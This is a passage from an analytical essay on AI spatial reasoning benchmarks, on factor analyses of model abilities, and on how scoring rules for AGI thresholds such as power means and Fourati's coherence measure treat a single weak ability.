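The scoring also leaves out much of what makes a floor plan useful. It does not measure the size or shape of rooms, although the agents have to draw them. Andon Labs also accepts a mirror image of the right plan as fully correct, though a builder who followed it would put the kitchen on the wrong side of the apartment. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, the whole task was to tell a shape from its mirror image. An agent that matches people on this benchmark has shown that it can work out from photographs how rooms connect, which is a spatial skill but a small part of drawing plans.

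### Furniture, robots and easy questions

Scores on some other practical tests have risen just as fast. The best result on a furniture-assembly test from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026. The score on the Ember-0 robot tasks rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The robot tasks also test physical action, though, and rising scores don't show how close a system is to human level without a comparison to people's scores on the same tasks.

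Two recent benchmarks of questions that people find easy seem to contradict each other. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the collection of intuitive visual tasks mentioned earlier, 20 people averaged 93.1% and the best model got 53.6%. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) has 544 questions, and the five best models got between 96% and 98% of them right.

The difference between the two sets of questions probably explains most of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* consists entirely of visual tasks, while *Humanity's First Exam* also has text questions, which the best models rarely get wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. A model can therefore average nearly 100% and still make most of its mistakes in visual perception.

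Kelly and colleagues also measured reliability. They counted a question as solved only if a model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants, and the average score of the five best models then fell to 86%. Even a small error rate can have this effect, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes random errors will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. That hardly matters for a single exam question, but someone who relies on a system to read hundreds of drawings needs it to be right every time.

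### How the results compare

The table leaves out tests for which there is no human score to set beside the model's.

| Test | Date | Best model | Its score | Human score | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, part | 2025 | GPT-5 | 70.8% | 88.9% | Average of the people tested |
| MentalBlackboard, text, one or two steps | February 2026 | o3 | 41% | 75% | Online workers |
| SpinBench | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.5% | 91.2% | Adults |
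| Mind's Eye | 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 80% | 30 non-expert adults |
| Spatial-IQ, counting | July 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 82.1% | NVIDIA's own annotators |
| Spatial-IQ, 90-degree rotation, typed | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 46.4% | NVIDIA's own annotators |
| Spatial-IQ, 90-degree rotation, pictures | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | 96.5% | NVIDIA's own annotators |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 2026 | Best of those tested | 53.6% | 93.1% | 20 people |
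| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Since May 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 | 0.586 | People who did 12 of the 50 apartments |

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from the age of the models. The table gives publication dates, and the models are often much older. The best scores on SpinBench and Mind's Eye belong to models from 2025. GPT-5.4, which got 8.3% of the Spatial-IQ totals right, scores 0.271 on the floor plans, less than half the human score. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, scores 0.497. The newest models would probably do better on the rotation and counting tests than the scores in the table, but the floor plan results don't show how much better.

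Progress is also uneven from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.145 on the floor plans, below Claude Opus 4.7's 0.245. A new model that is better at programming or mathematics may not have better spatial skills.

Models also take these tests under different conditions. The floor-plan agents can look at their photographs repeatedly, take notes and practise on dozens of similar apartments. In Spatial-IQ, the prompt included an instruction to answer in as few words as possible, which could lower the scores of models that do better when they write out their steps. The tools and other software around a model can also greatly affect its score.

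A model can do better than people on some questions in a benchmark and worse on others. GPT-5 was better than people at judging which object was closer but much worse at choosing how a scene looks from another side. GPT-6 Astra's results on *FlowBench* were similarly mixed. A claim that AI has reached human-level spatial reasoning therefore needs to specify the task and how people were tested, since the human score in Spatial-IQ doubled when people chose from pictures instead of typing a number.

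### What an expert baseline would add

None of these studies identifies its comparison group as experts in a spatial field. Sinha and colleagues say theirs were not experts, and they expect that experts might have scored differently. Yilmaz and colleagues used online workers. Andon Labs calls its baseline "Human". The NVIDIA employees who took the Spatial-IQ tests label data for a living. They answered questions in batches of 100 of the same type, after three practice items with answers, so by the end of each batch they were well practised at that type of question, which is different from having an architect's expertise.

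Matching the average of such a group is much easier than reaching expert level. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that scores 80% matches the median person, but it would need about 93% to reach the 90th percentile, which Morris and colleagues require for an Expert AGI. These studies mostly report averages, so readers can't work out the 90th percentile.

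Experts might not do better on every test. Stieff's expert chemists were no better than novices at rotating block figures, so an expert baseline for Spatial-IQ or Mind's Eye might look a lot like the current one. Architects would presumably do much better than most people at working out a floor plan from photographs, because they know how apartments usually fit together. A model that ties with ordinary people on the floor plans could therefore still be far behind professionals, and testing this would require a group of architects to do all 50 apartments.

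## Is spatial ability a separate ability in AI models?

Spatial ability doesn't seem to be separate in AI models in the way it is in people, though the evidence is weak. Across models, scores on spatial tests mostly rise and fall with scores on other tests, and researchers have not yet found a general spatial factor like the one in the twin studies. But these comparisons use small sets of closely related models, and they can't detect a weakness that all the models share. Experiments on individual models are more informative. They suggest that much of the difficulty with spatial tests comes from seeing the picture, but that some of it remains when the problem is put into words.

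### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers can run a factor analysis on AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this with 29 language models and 27 text tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 text tests and found a general factor on which every test loaded. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average loading was 0.81.

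Newer studies of non-visual tests also find one large dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests, such as recalling lists and naming colours. The largest dimension explained less of the variance in that study, perhaps because the tests were less similar.

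The percentages in the table below are only roughly comparable. Factor analysis counts only the variance that tests share. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance of any kind, including each test's own noise, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained | Visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors | None |
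| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by the general factor | None |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Up to 39 | About half by the first component | A few |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor | None |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% by the first component | None |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | 55% by the first component | All |

### Where visual tests fall

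Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, includes a few visual tests. All the benchmarks, including one on producing computer-aided designs, had positive weights in the first component. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but relatively poor at understanding video (weight −0.35), predicting where a falling ball will land (−0.28) and solving the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (−0.26).

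This second component doesn't look like a spatial factor, because it puts research-level mathematics on the same side as the visual tests. Epoch AI noticed that the five models scoring highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so the component may mostly reflect which skills each company worked on.

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) come closest to answering this question in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*. They compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and visual skills, such as judging relative positions in a picture, pointing to free space on a table, and piecing together a layout from several views. None of the benchmarks consists mainly of mental rotation or paper folding. All 12 loaded positively on the first component.

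That component could be spatial ability or just general capability. To find out, Navasardyan and Davtyan also calculated the main component of nine benchmarks not meant to test spatial skill, including tests of document reading and graduate-level science. Across the 32 models with enough scores, the two components correlated at 0.95, so a model's rank on the general benchmarks closely predicts its overall rank on the spatial ones.

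They then removed the effect of general capability from the scores on each spatial benchmark. The average strength of the correlation between two benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs correlating above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6, out of 66. The 0.25 overstates what the benchmarks still had in common, because it ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative, and because with 51 models the average strength would be about 0.11 even if the tests were unrelated.

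Only three pairs of benchmarks stayed nearly as strongly correlated as before. In one of those pairs, both benchmarks involve pointing to a place in an image. Two other benchmarks, one on video walkthroughs and one on comparing several images, became negatively correlated (−0.36). This looks like a handful of narrow skills, unlike the single spatial factor in the twin studies. But Navasardyan and Davtyan did not fit a single spatial factor to what remained, so they haven't ruled one out.

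Developers can also raise spatial scores without raising everything else. On the four benchmarks that best distinguished the models, a small Tencent model trained for robotics and spatial tasks ranked sixth, just ahead of Google's much more general Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. Models might have one underlying ability that improves everything, or companies might work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same test scores, but the Tencent model's ranking supports the second explanation.

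This kind of analysis can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. If every model's mental rotation score dropped by 30 points, the correlations wouldn't change, because the differences between the models' scores would stay the same. A single factor can therefore explain most of the differences between models even when they are far worse than people at rotation and far better at mathematics, as many of the 2025 models were.

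### Few models and fewer families

The small samples of models are a serious problem. If two tests correlate at 0.5 in a sample of 18 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.78. In a sample of 2,660 unrelated people, it would run from 0.47 to 0.53.

Models are also not independent of each other. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and point out that many are modified copies of a few base models. Counting each copy as an independent model makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the biggest families. Navasardyan and Davtyan's sample has a milder version of this problem. Their list of 51 models includes 19 that are Alibaba's Qwen models or built on them, and another 11 from Shanghai AI Lab's InternVL family. If a family's training included a lot of pointing and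 little video, those two skills would look like separate factors because of the training data rather than how abilities are organised.

Differences in model size and age also distort the correlations between abilities. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 16 together, nearly every ability would correlate strongly, because older children do better at almost everything. AI samples similarly mix models of very different sizes from different years. When Hou and colleagues adjusted for model size, the first component's share of the variance fell from 39% to 27%.

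Smaller factors are especially unreliable. Hou and colleagues found two factors. When they repeatedly resampled the model families and reran the analysis, the weaker factor scored between 0.42 and 0.995 on an index where 1 means it came out identical. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports up to three factors, and Haznitrama and colleagues report only one.

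Researchers also disagree about whether tests that supposedly measure the same ability go together:

- In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), 18 models took 24 tasks with biological images, some of them spatial. Tasks of the same type correlated at 0.75 on average and tasks of different types at 0.53.
- Hou and colleagues grouped their tests as psychologists do, into categories such as working memory and social reasoning. Tests in the same group correlated no more strongly than tests in different groups. Adding the groups to a prediction of how new model families would score helped no more than many random groupings did.
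- Epoch AI found the reverse of the human pattern in its own benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.68 within categories and 0.79 between them.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling sets of tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different ones.

One result from Haznitrama and colleagues hints at a separate visual ability. Models' scores on image-based reasoning puzzles were almost uncorrelated with their average on general benchmarks (0.09) but strongly correlated with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles (0.87). However, the second correlation is based on six models, so its 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.99.

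Comparing many questions within one model avoids the problem of having too few models to compare. Rim and colleagues did this with their stacked boxes and found that results on the two mental rotation tasks were more closely related to each other than to results on counting, in people and in four of the eight models.

### Seeing and reasoning

A model can fail a spatial test because it misreads the picture or because it can't work out the answer. Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving it the same problem as text. They have done this most often with Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes the usual method, which replaces each figure with symbols for its type, size and colour. A row with a small, a medium and a large triangle might become "triangle 1, triangle 2, triangle 3", which keeps the rule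 the same but doesn't require the model to interpret a picture.

Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on text versions of Raven-type puzzles than on the images. The models beat most people on the text versions but did worse than most on the images. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that perception was probably the bottleneck. They also cite an engineer who enlarged some abstract grid puzzles without changing their logic and found that models' scores fell sharply, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

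The gap was still there in 2026. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that models did better with text than with images on all three tests. People showed the opposite pattern on the Raven-type puzzles, scoring about 81% with images and 43% to 44% with text. The text and image puzzles were different, though, so the results don't show how many points a model loses when the same puzzle is presented as an image. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026, so the 15-to-40-point range may be out of date. Perception was still the main source of errors on Google's easy questions in November 2026.

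Another of their tests comes closer to measuring spatial ability. The test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it was given a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no extra information. GPT-5 evidently could keep track of the boxes but had trouble doing so from a picture alone.

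These results don't show that spatial reasoning itself is intact, because Raven's matrices mainly test fluid reasoning, and turning them into symbols leaves little that is spatial. Tests of rotation in words are better evidence. When researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, text versions of the tests in SPACE, with no images, it scored 43% on mental rotation and 59% on perspective-taking, where guessing would score 25%.

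### Removing a direction inside a model

In November 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the same model's internal state during such tasks (*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*). They looked for a part linked to vision, removed it, and checked which abilities suffered.

A model represents each word or piece of an image as a list of thousands of numbers, or state, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers averaged the states for text and for images and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and a state can lie more or less far along it. They then removed the part of each state that lay along this direction while the model answered questions in words. If *h* is the state and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. For example, if a state had only two numbers,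 removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) would leave (0, 4).

| Text-only task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easy | 78% | 23% |
| Mental rotation, hard | 61% | 15% |
| Paper folding, easy | 89% | 50% |
| Perspective-taking, easy | 54% | 32% |
| Perspective-taking, hard | 62% | 36% |
| Recalling colours and materials from a description | 100% | 29% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 88% | 77% |
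| Working out who is lying | 58% | 56% |

Removing any direction might hurt performance, so the researchers also removed five random ones. Removing these lowered the mental rotation score by 7 points on average, with results ranging from an 18-point drop to a 6-point gain. Removing the vision-linked direction lowered it by 55 points. On perspective-taking, no random direction changed the score by more than 4 points.

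The fall from 78% to 23% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model often didn't finish its answers. It finished about three-quarters of its mental rotation answers before the change and 40% after it, and that difference could account for up to two-thirds of the fall. Perspective-taking is better evidence, because the model still finished nearly all its answers but got more of them wrong.

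The direction isn't specifically spatial either. Recall of the colours in a described scene also collapsed, though it requires no rotation or layout. In a smaller model from the same family, colour recall barely changed (from 100% to 96%) while perspective-taking roughly halved, which is closer to what we would expect if spatial ability were separate. But that model also got much worse at keeping track of objects that someone repeatedly repainted.

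This evidence resembles evidence from people with brain damage. It shows that the models use something linked to vision when they solve spatial problems in words, and that some kinds of logic depend on it much less. It doesn't show that the models form anything like a mental picture. The direction may not come from vision training, because removing a similar one from a text-only Qwen model also hurt spatial tasks more than logical ones.

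### Algebra, code and tools

A system can also get spatial answers by arithmetic, as the coordinate method does for paper folding. Mental rotation has a similar shortcut. Take a small figure of four cubes, built by stepping one cube east, one north and one up, and write each step as a row of numbers:

- east: 1, 0, 0
- north: 0, 1, 0
- up: 0, 0, 1

The determinant of this table, a standard calculation in algebra, is 1. Turning the figure changes the rows but not the determinant. After a quarter turn, the steps are north, west and up, and the determinant is still 1. In the mirror image, where the last step goes down, it is −1, whichever way the figure is turned. A solver who knows the steps can therefore tell a rotated copy from a mirror image by checking the sign of the determinant. The solver would take the same time at every angle, as Stieff's chemists did with familiar molecules.

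A model that can run code can handle larger figures made of cubes by trying all 24 rotations. But the code needs the cubes' coordinates, so a model given a drawing still has to work out their positions correctly.

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model's own methods. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on grids of coloured squares, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, though the games aren't a test of spatial ability as such.

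The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it keeps. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The two headline scores come from different settings for the amount of reasoning, but at the highest setting the gap was almost as large, 62.7% against 98.6%. The better harness also cost less in the headline runs, about $19,000 against $26,000.

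GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state. People may do something similar, but a player who watches shapes move on a screen probably relies more on spatial ability.

### What the system achieves or how it does it

If AGI is defined by what a system achieves, any of these methods is acceptable. An engineering firm that needs to know whether two parts will collide doesn't care whether the answer comes from a mental picture, a determinant or a design program. An outside tester often can't tell which method a system used. The definition does have to specify the harness, because GPT-6 Astra could pass or fail a 90% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 depending on which harness the tester chose.

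Special methods may not be acceptable in a test of spatial ability, because the test's items stand in for many other tasks. Psychologists ask people to match drawings of cubes because those who do well tend to do well on other spatial problems, and a special method can break that link. Computing a determinant works on figures made of cubes but doesn't help with judging whether a coat will fit in a drawer.

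Khoja and Hiscott call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can process a very long conversation seems to have long-term memory, but this approach fails over weeks or months. Writing code to solve rotation puzzles could be another such contortion, or it could be a good way to reason about space. A tester could find out by giving the system many unfamiliar kinds of spatial problems, with and without tools. If it also does well on problems that have no ready formula, there is much less reason to object to its method.

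## Should one weak ability keep a system below the threshold?

The answer depends on what the threshold is for. If passing it means that a system can do any cognitive task people can do, a severe spatial weakness should keep a system below the threshold, however good it is at everything else. If the threshold marks the point where AI begins to speed up its own development, the weakness may hardly matter. Under most of the proposed scoring rules, a spatial weakness barely affects the result. On the 100-point scale in *A Definition of AGI*, a system with no visual reasoning could score 97. It could also pass a stricter rule that sets a minimum for each broad ability.

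### Every ability must pass

The phrase "all cognitive tasks" seems to mean every task without exception, and Burnell and colleagues interpret their ten-faculty profiles in roughly this way. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence.

There is also a practical argument that a weak ability holds back the strong ones. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine, whose worst component limits its power. In its example, a system that scores 90 overall but zero for storing long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia and couldn't build on last week's work. The paper also argues that poor visual reasoning limits how well AI agents can use complex software, so a spatial weakness could matter in office work too.

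The engine comparison suits memory better than spatial reasoning, because nearly every long project needs memory, while a treasurer's work needs very little spatial ability. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their faculties to matter for some real-world work, but say researchers still have to show this empirically.

Another objection to requiring a machine to beat the human median on all ten faculties is that most people would fail too. If people's scores follow bell curves and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. (With that correlation, each faculty score behaves like a number of its own minus one number shared by all ten. All ten scores are above the median only if the shared number is the smallest of the 11.) Burnell and colleagues don't apply the term AGI to a machine that meets this standard.

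This is a reason to lower the minimum for each ability rather than remove it. Under the same assumptions, about three-quarters of people are above the 5th percentile on all ten faculties. A minimum at that level would allow ordinary unevenness but still exclude a system that was nearly helpless at one thing.

### Strength can make up for weakness

Compensatory scoring, such as adding up points, lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The best argument for it is that people also compensate for their weaknesses. Among geologists who knew their field well, those with low spatial scores mapped rock structures as well as those with high scores. Some experts in spatial fields have no visual imagery.

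But compensation doesn't work for every task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that someone who tends to forget planned errands can make up for it with careful planning, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car without having learned the movements. A scoring rule that always or never allows compensation will therefore misjudge some tasks.

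To compensate for a weakness, a system must also notice when something has gone wrong. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people can recover from their mistakes because they monitor their own performance, even when a machine would do the individual steps better. In its example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code kept following a bad strategy in a chess endgame. The paper acknowledges that newer models may not make this particular mistake, but the general point also applies to spatial weakness. A system that can recognize that it reads building plans poorly can run a geometry program or ask a surveyor. Otherwise, it will confidently make errors such as putting a door on the wrong side.

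### Four ways to combine ten scores

Scoring rules differ in how much they let strong abilities make up for weak ones. Suppose a system has *n* scores, each between 0 and 1, where 1 means full marks.

- Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by *n*.
- Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the *n*th root.
- Harmonic mean: add up 1 divided by each score, then divide *n* by the total.
- Minimum: take the lowest score.

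Two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.5 under the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.1 respectively. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, because a point gained on one ability makes up for a point lost on another, while the minimum is fully non-compensatory, because only the lowest score counts.

All four belong to the family of power means. A power mean raises every score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum.

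Suppose a system gets full marks on everything in *A Definition of AGI* except visual reasoning and spatial scanning, where it gets zero. These two items are worth three of the ten points for visual processing, so the system scores 0.7 in that domain and 1 in the other nine. The table shows its result under each rule, along with results for systems that score lower in visual processing.

| Visual processing score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
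|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.959 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.940 | 0.912 | 0.870 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.526 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the system with no visual reasoning, the three means are almost identical, and all would clear a 95% pass mark. Changing from an arithmetic to a geometric mean makes a big difference only when the score for a whole domain is close to zero. If one domain's score is exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, because it multiplies the scores. The harmonic mean is strictly undefined there, because it requires dividing by zero, but it approaches zero as the weak score does.

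A system can score zero and still have some ability, which is a problem for rules that fail any system with a zero. *A Definition of AGI* awards its visual reasoning points all or nothing, so a system just below the 80% pass mark on all five benchmarks would get the same zero as one that guessed. Rounding down like this lowers a sum by two points out of 100, but it could reduce a geometric mean to zero.

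The minimum can also fail a capable system because of one noisy test result. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If those errors are independent, the system passes all ten tests only about 60% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by using longer tests or repeating any test that a system narrowly fails.

### Fourati's measure

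The best-known total score for an AI system's progress towards AGI depends heavily on which mean is used. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean can make a system look general even if it fails completely at reasoning or memory. He recalculated the published scores with different values of *p*, which sets the type of mean. His starting figure for GPT-5 is 58%, from an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*; the current version gives 57%.

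| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The last row is Fourati's proposed measure. He plots the power mean against *p*, takes the area under the curve between −1 and 1, and divides by 2, the width of that range. He does this to avoid committing to one view of how much compensation to allow. He leaves out the minimum because it doesn't change until the weakest domain improves, which makes it a poor indicator of progress.

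GPT-5's fall from 58% to 24% comes mainly from its zero for long-term memory storage, not from visual processing, where it scored 40%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is three points higher, and its geometric mean is roughly 55% instead of 16%.

A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but GPT-5's is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. The choice of replacement value affects the results, although he considers one millionth too small to do so. With one thousandth instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31%. Likewise, a system with nine perfect domains and a zero for visual processing has a geometric mean of 25% with his value and 50% with the larger one. There is no obvious reason to prefer either value, so small differences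 between systems on this measure mean little if any of them has a zero.

Fourati also defends the measure by arguing that it agrees with hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human-level ability are different units, and two models are too few to show that the two are correlated.

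Fourati's measure would also do little to expose a spatial weakness, because it penalises a system very heavily for failing totally in a domain but hardly at all for failing totally in one skill within a domain. The system with no visual reasoning or spatial scanning scores about 96.5%, almost the same as with a simple average. It would score about 38% if its visual processing were zero.

### Failures inside a faculty

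Fourati applies his measure to domain scores, which are averages, so a failure in one skill can be hidden before the stricter rule is applied. The system in the worked example scores 0.7 for visual processing. A system with perfect spatial skills that couldn't generate any images or video would also score 0.7, because generation is worth three points as well. Neither the total nor the ten-domain profile would distinguish a system that can't generate images or video from one that can't reason about space.

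Averaging can also hide a severe weakness within one of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. Equal weighting would make spatial problem solving a twentieth of the problem-solving score. Suppose a system is two standard deviations above the human average on the rest of problem solving and three below it on the spatial part. Its problem-solving score would still be 1.75 standard deviations above the human average, though 99.9% of people would beat it on the spatial part.

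*HumanSightBench*, a 2026 benchmark that divides visual perception into 21 abilities, shows that real models can be very uneven within a single faculty. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. No model scored above 50.0% on visual reasoning or above 27.5% on counting. All the models failed the same 28.1% of the visual reasoning items, so choosing a different model would not have avoided the weakness.

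One remedy is to use the stricter geometric mean both within each ability and across abilities. Fourati's appendix does this for GPT-5, whose visual processing score falls from 40% to about 1% because it had zeros for visual reasoning and spatial scanning. With his floor, the same change lowers the visual processing score of the system in the worked example from 0.7 to about 0.016 and its overall geometric mean from 0.965 to 0.66. In this example, using the geometric mean within visual processing therefore affects the overall score far more than using it only across abilities.

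The table applies several possible rules to that same system. The pass marks are illustrative, except for the 100 points that *A Definition of AGI* equates with AGI.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 100 | 97 | Fail |
| Total of at least 95 | 97 | Pass |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains at least 0.95 | 0.965 | Pass |
| Every domain at least 0.5 | Lowest is 0.7 | Pass |
| Every domain at least 0.8 | Lowest is 0.7 | Fail |
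| Geometric mean at both levels at least 0.95 | 0.66 | Fail |

Setting a minimum for every narrow skill would catch the failure, but it would also fail nearly everyone. With 40 narrow skills and the same correlation of 0.5, only one person in 41 would be above the median on all of them. Testers who set minimums for narrow skills need low thresholds or a short list of skills they consider essential.

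### Is the human profile the right standard?

The argument so far has taken the human set of abilities as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that standard in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general if it covers more goals and environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and they see no way to weight them that isn't arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, they write, another equally plausible model will give a very different number. Fourati's results for GPT-5 illustrate this, since they run from 58% to 0% depending on *p*.

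Vision is one of their examples. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene takes complex processing and seems to show intelligence, but it isn't clear that it belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. But leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought. They conclude that any construct combining the two is a human invention that could have been put together differently.

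Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that such mistakes don't by themselves count against a system's general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't count against people's. This argument is persuasive about isolated errors, but less persuasive about a system that fails at rotation, folding and perspective-taking in many formats, because such a system is generally unable to do something people do all day.

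Their view also implies a risk in defining the threshold to require every human ability. They expect AI to keep its unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and doubt that it will go through a broadly humanlike stage. If they are right, a system could far surpass people in most areas long before it met such a definition. They cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for an AI that acts just like us may be caught off guard.

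Still, arbitrary weights can be useful. A driving test is also arbitrary in which manoeuvres it includes and how many mistakes it allows, but it separates people who can drive from people who can't. The human profile is also a sensible reference for asking whether a machine could take over people's work, since people designed most workplaces, tools and documents for themselves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger against calling such a threshold a measure of intelligence in general.

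*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a similar objection to "human-level intelligence". People differ widely, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities or choose a set of tasks. Even a fixed human baseline wouldn't be a standard of generality, because people fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, including spatial reasoning, and people don't notice the many things they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. They add that a system with limited resources does better by specialising, so the best AI for folding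 proteins is unlikely to be the best one for folding laundry.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since the first is about what a brain could do in principle and the second is about what it can do in a lifetime.

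Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence," meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They reject checklists of abilities because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited.

A system that can't yet rotate shapes could still meet this definition, but one that can't learn to would not. On this point, "any task humans can do" is stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". The box-counting experiments give a rough idea of what a test would involve, since training greatly improved one model but left it well below the human score. But Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how much time or data a system may use, so two testers could disagree about whether such a result counts as adapting. They also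 don't say how to decide which tasks are useful.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson, they consider three levels of evidence. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They believe that leading language models have reached this level, and that many qualities associated with human thought are inessential. The expert level doesn't separately require spatial ability, though practical reasoning could include some.

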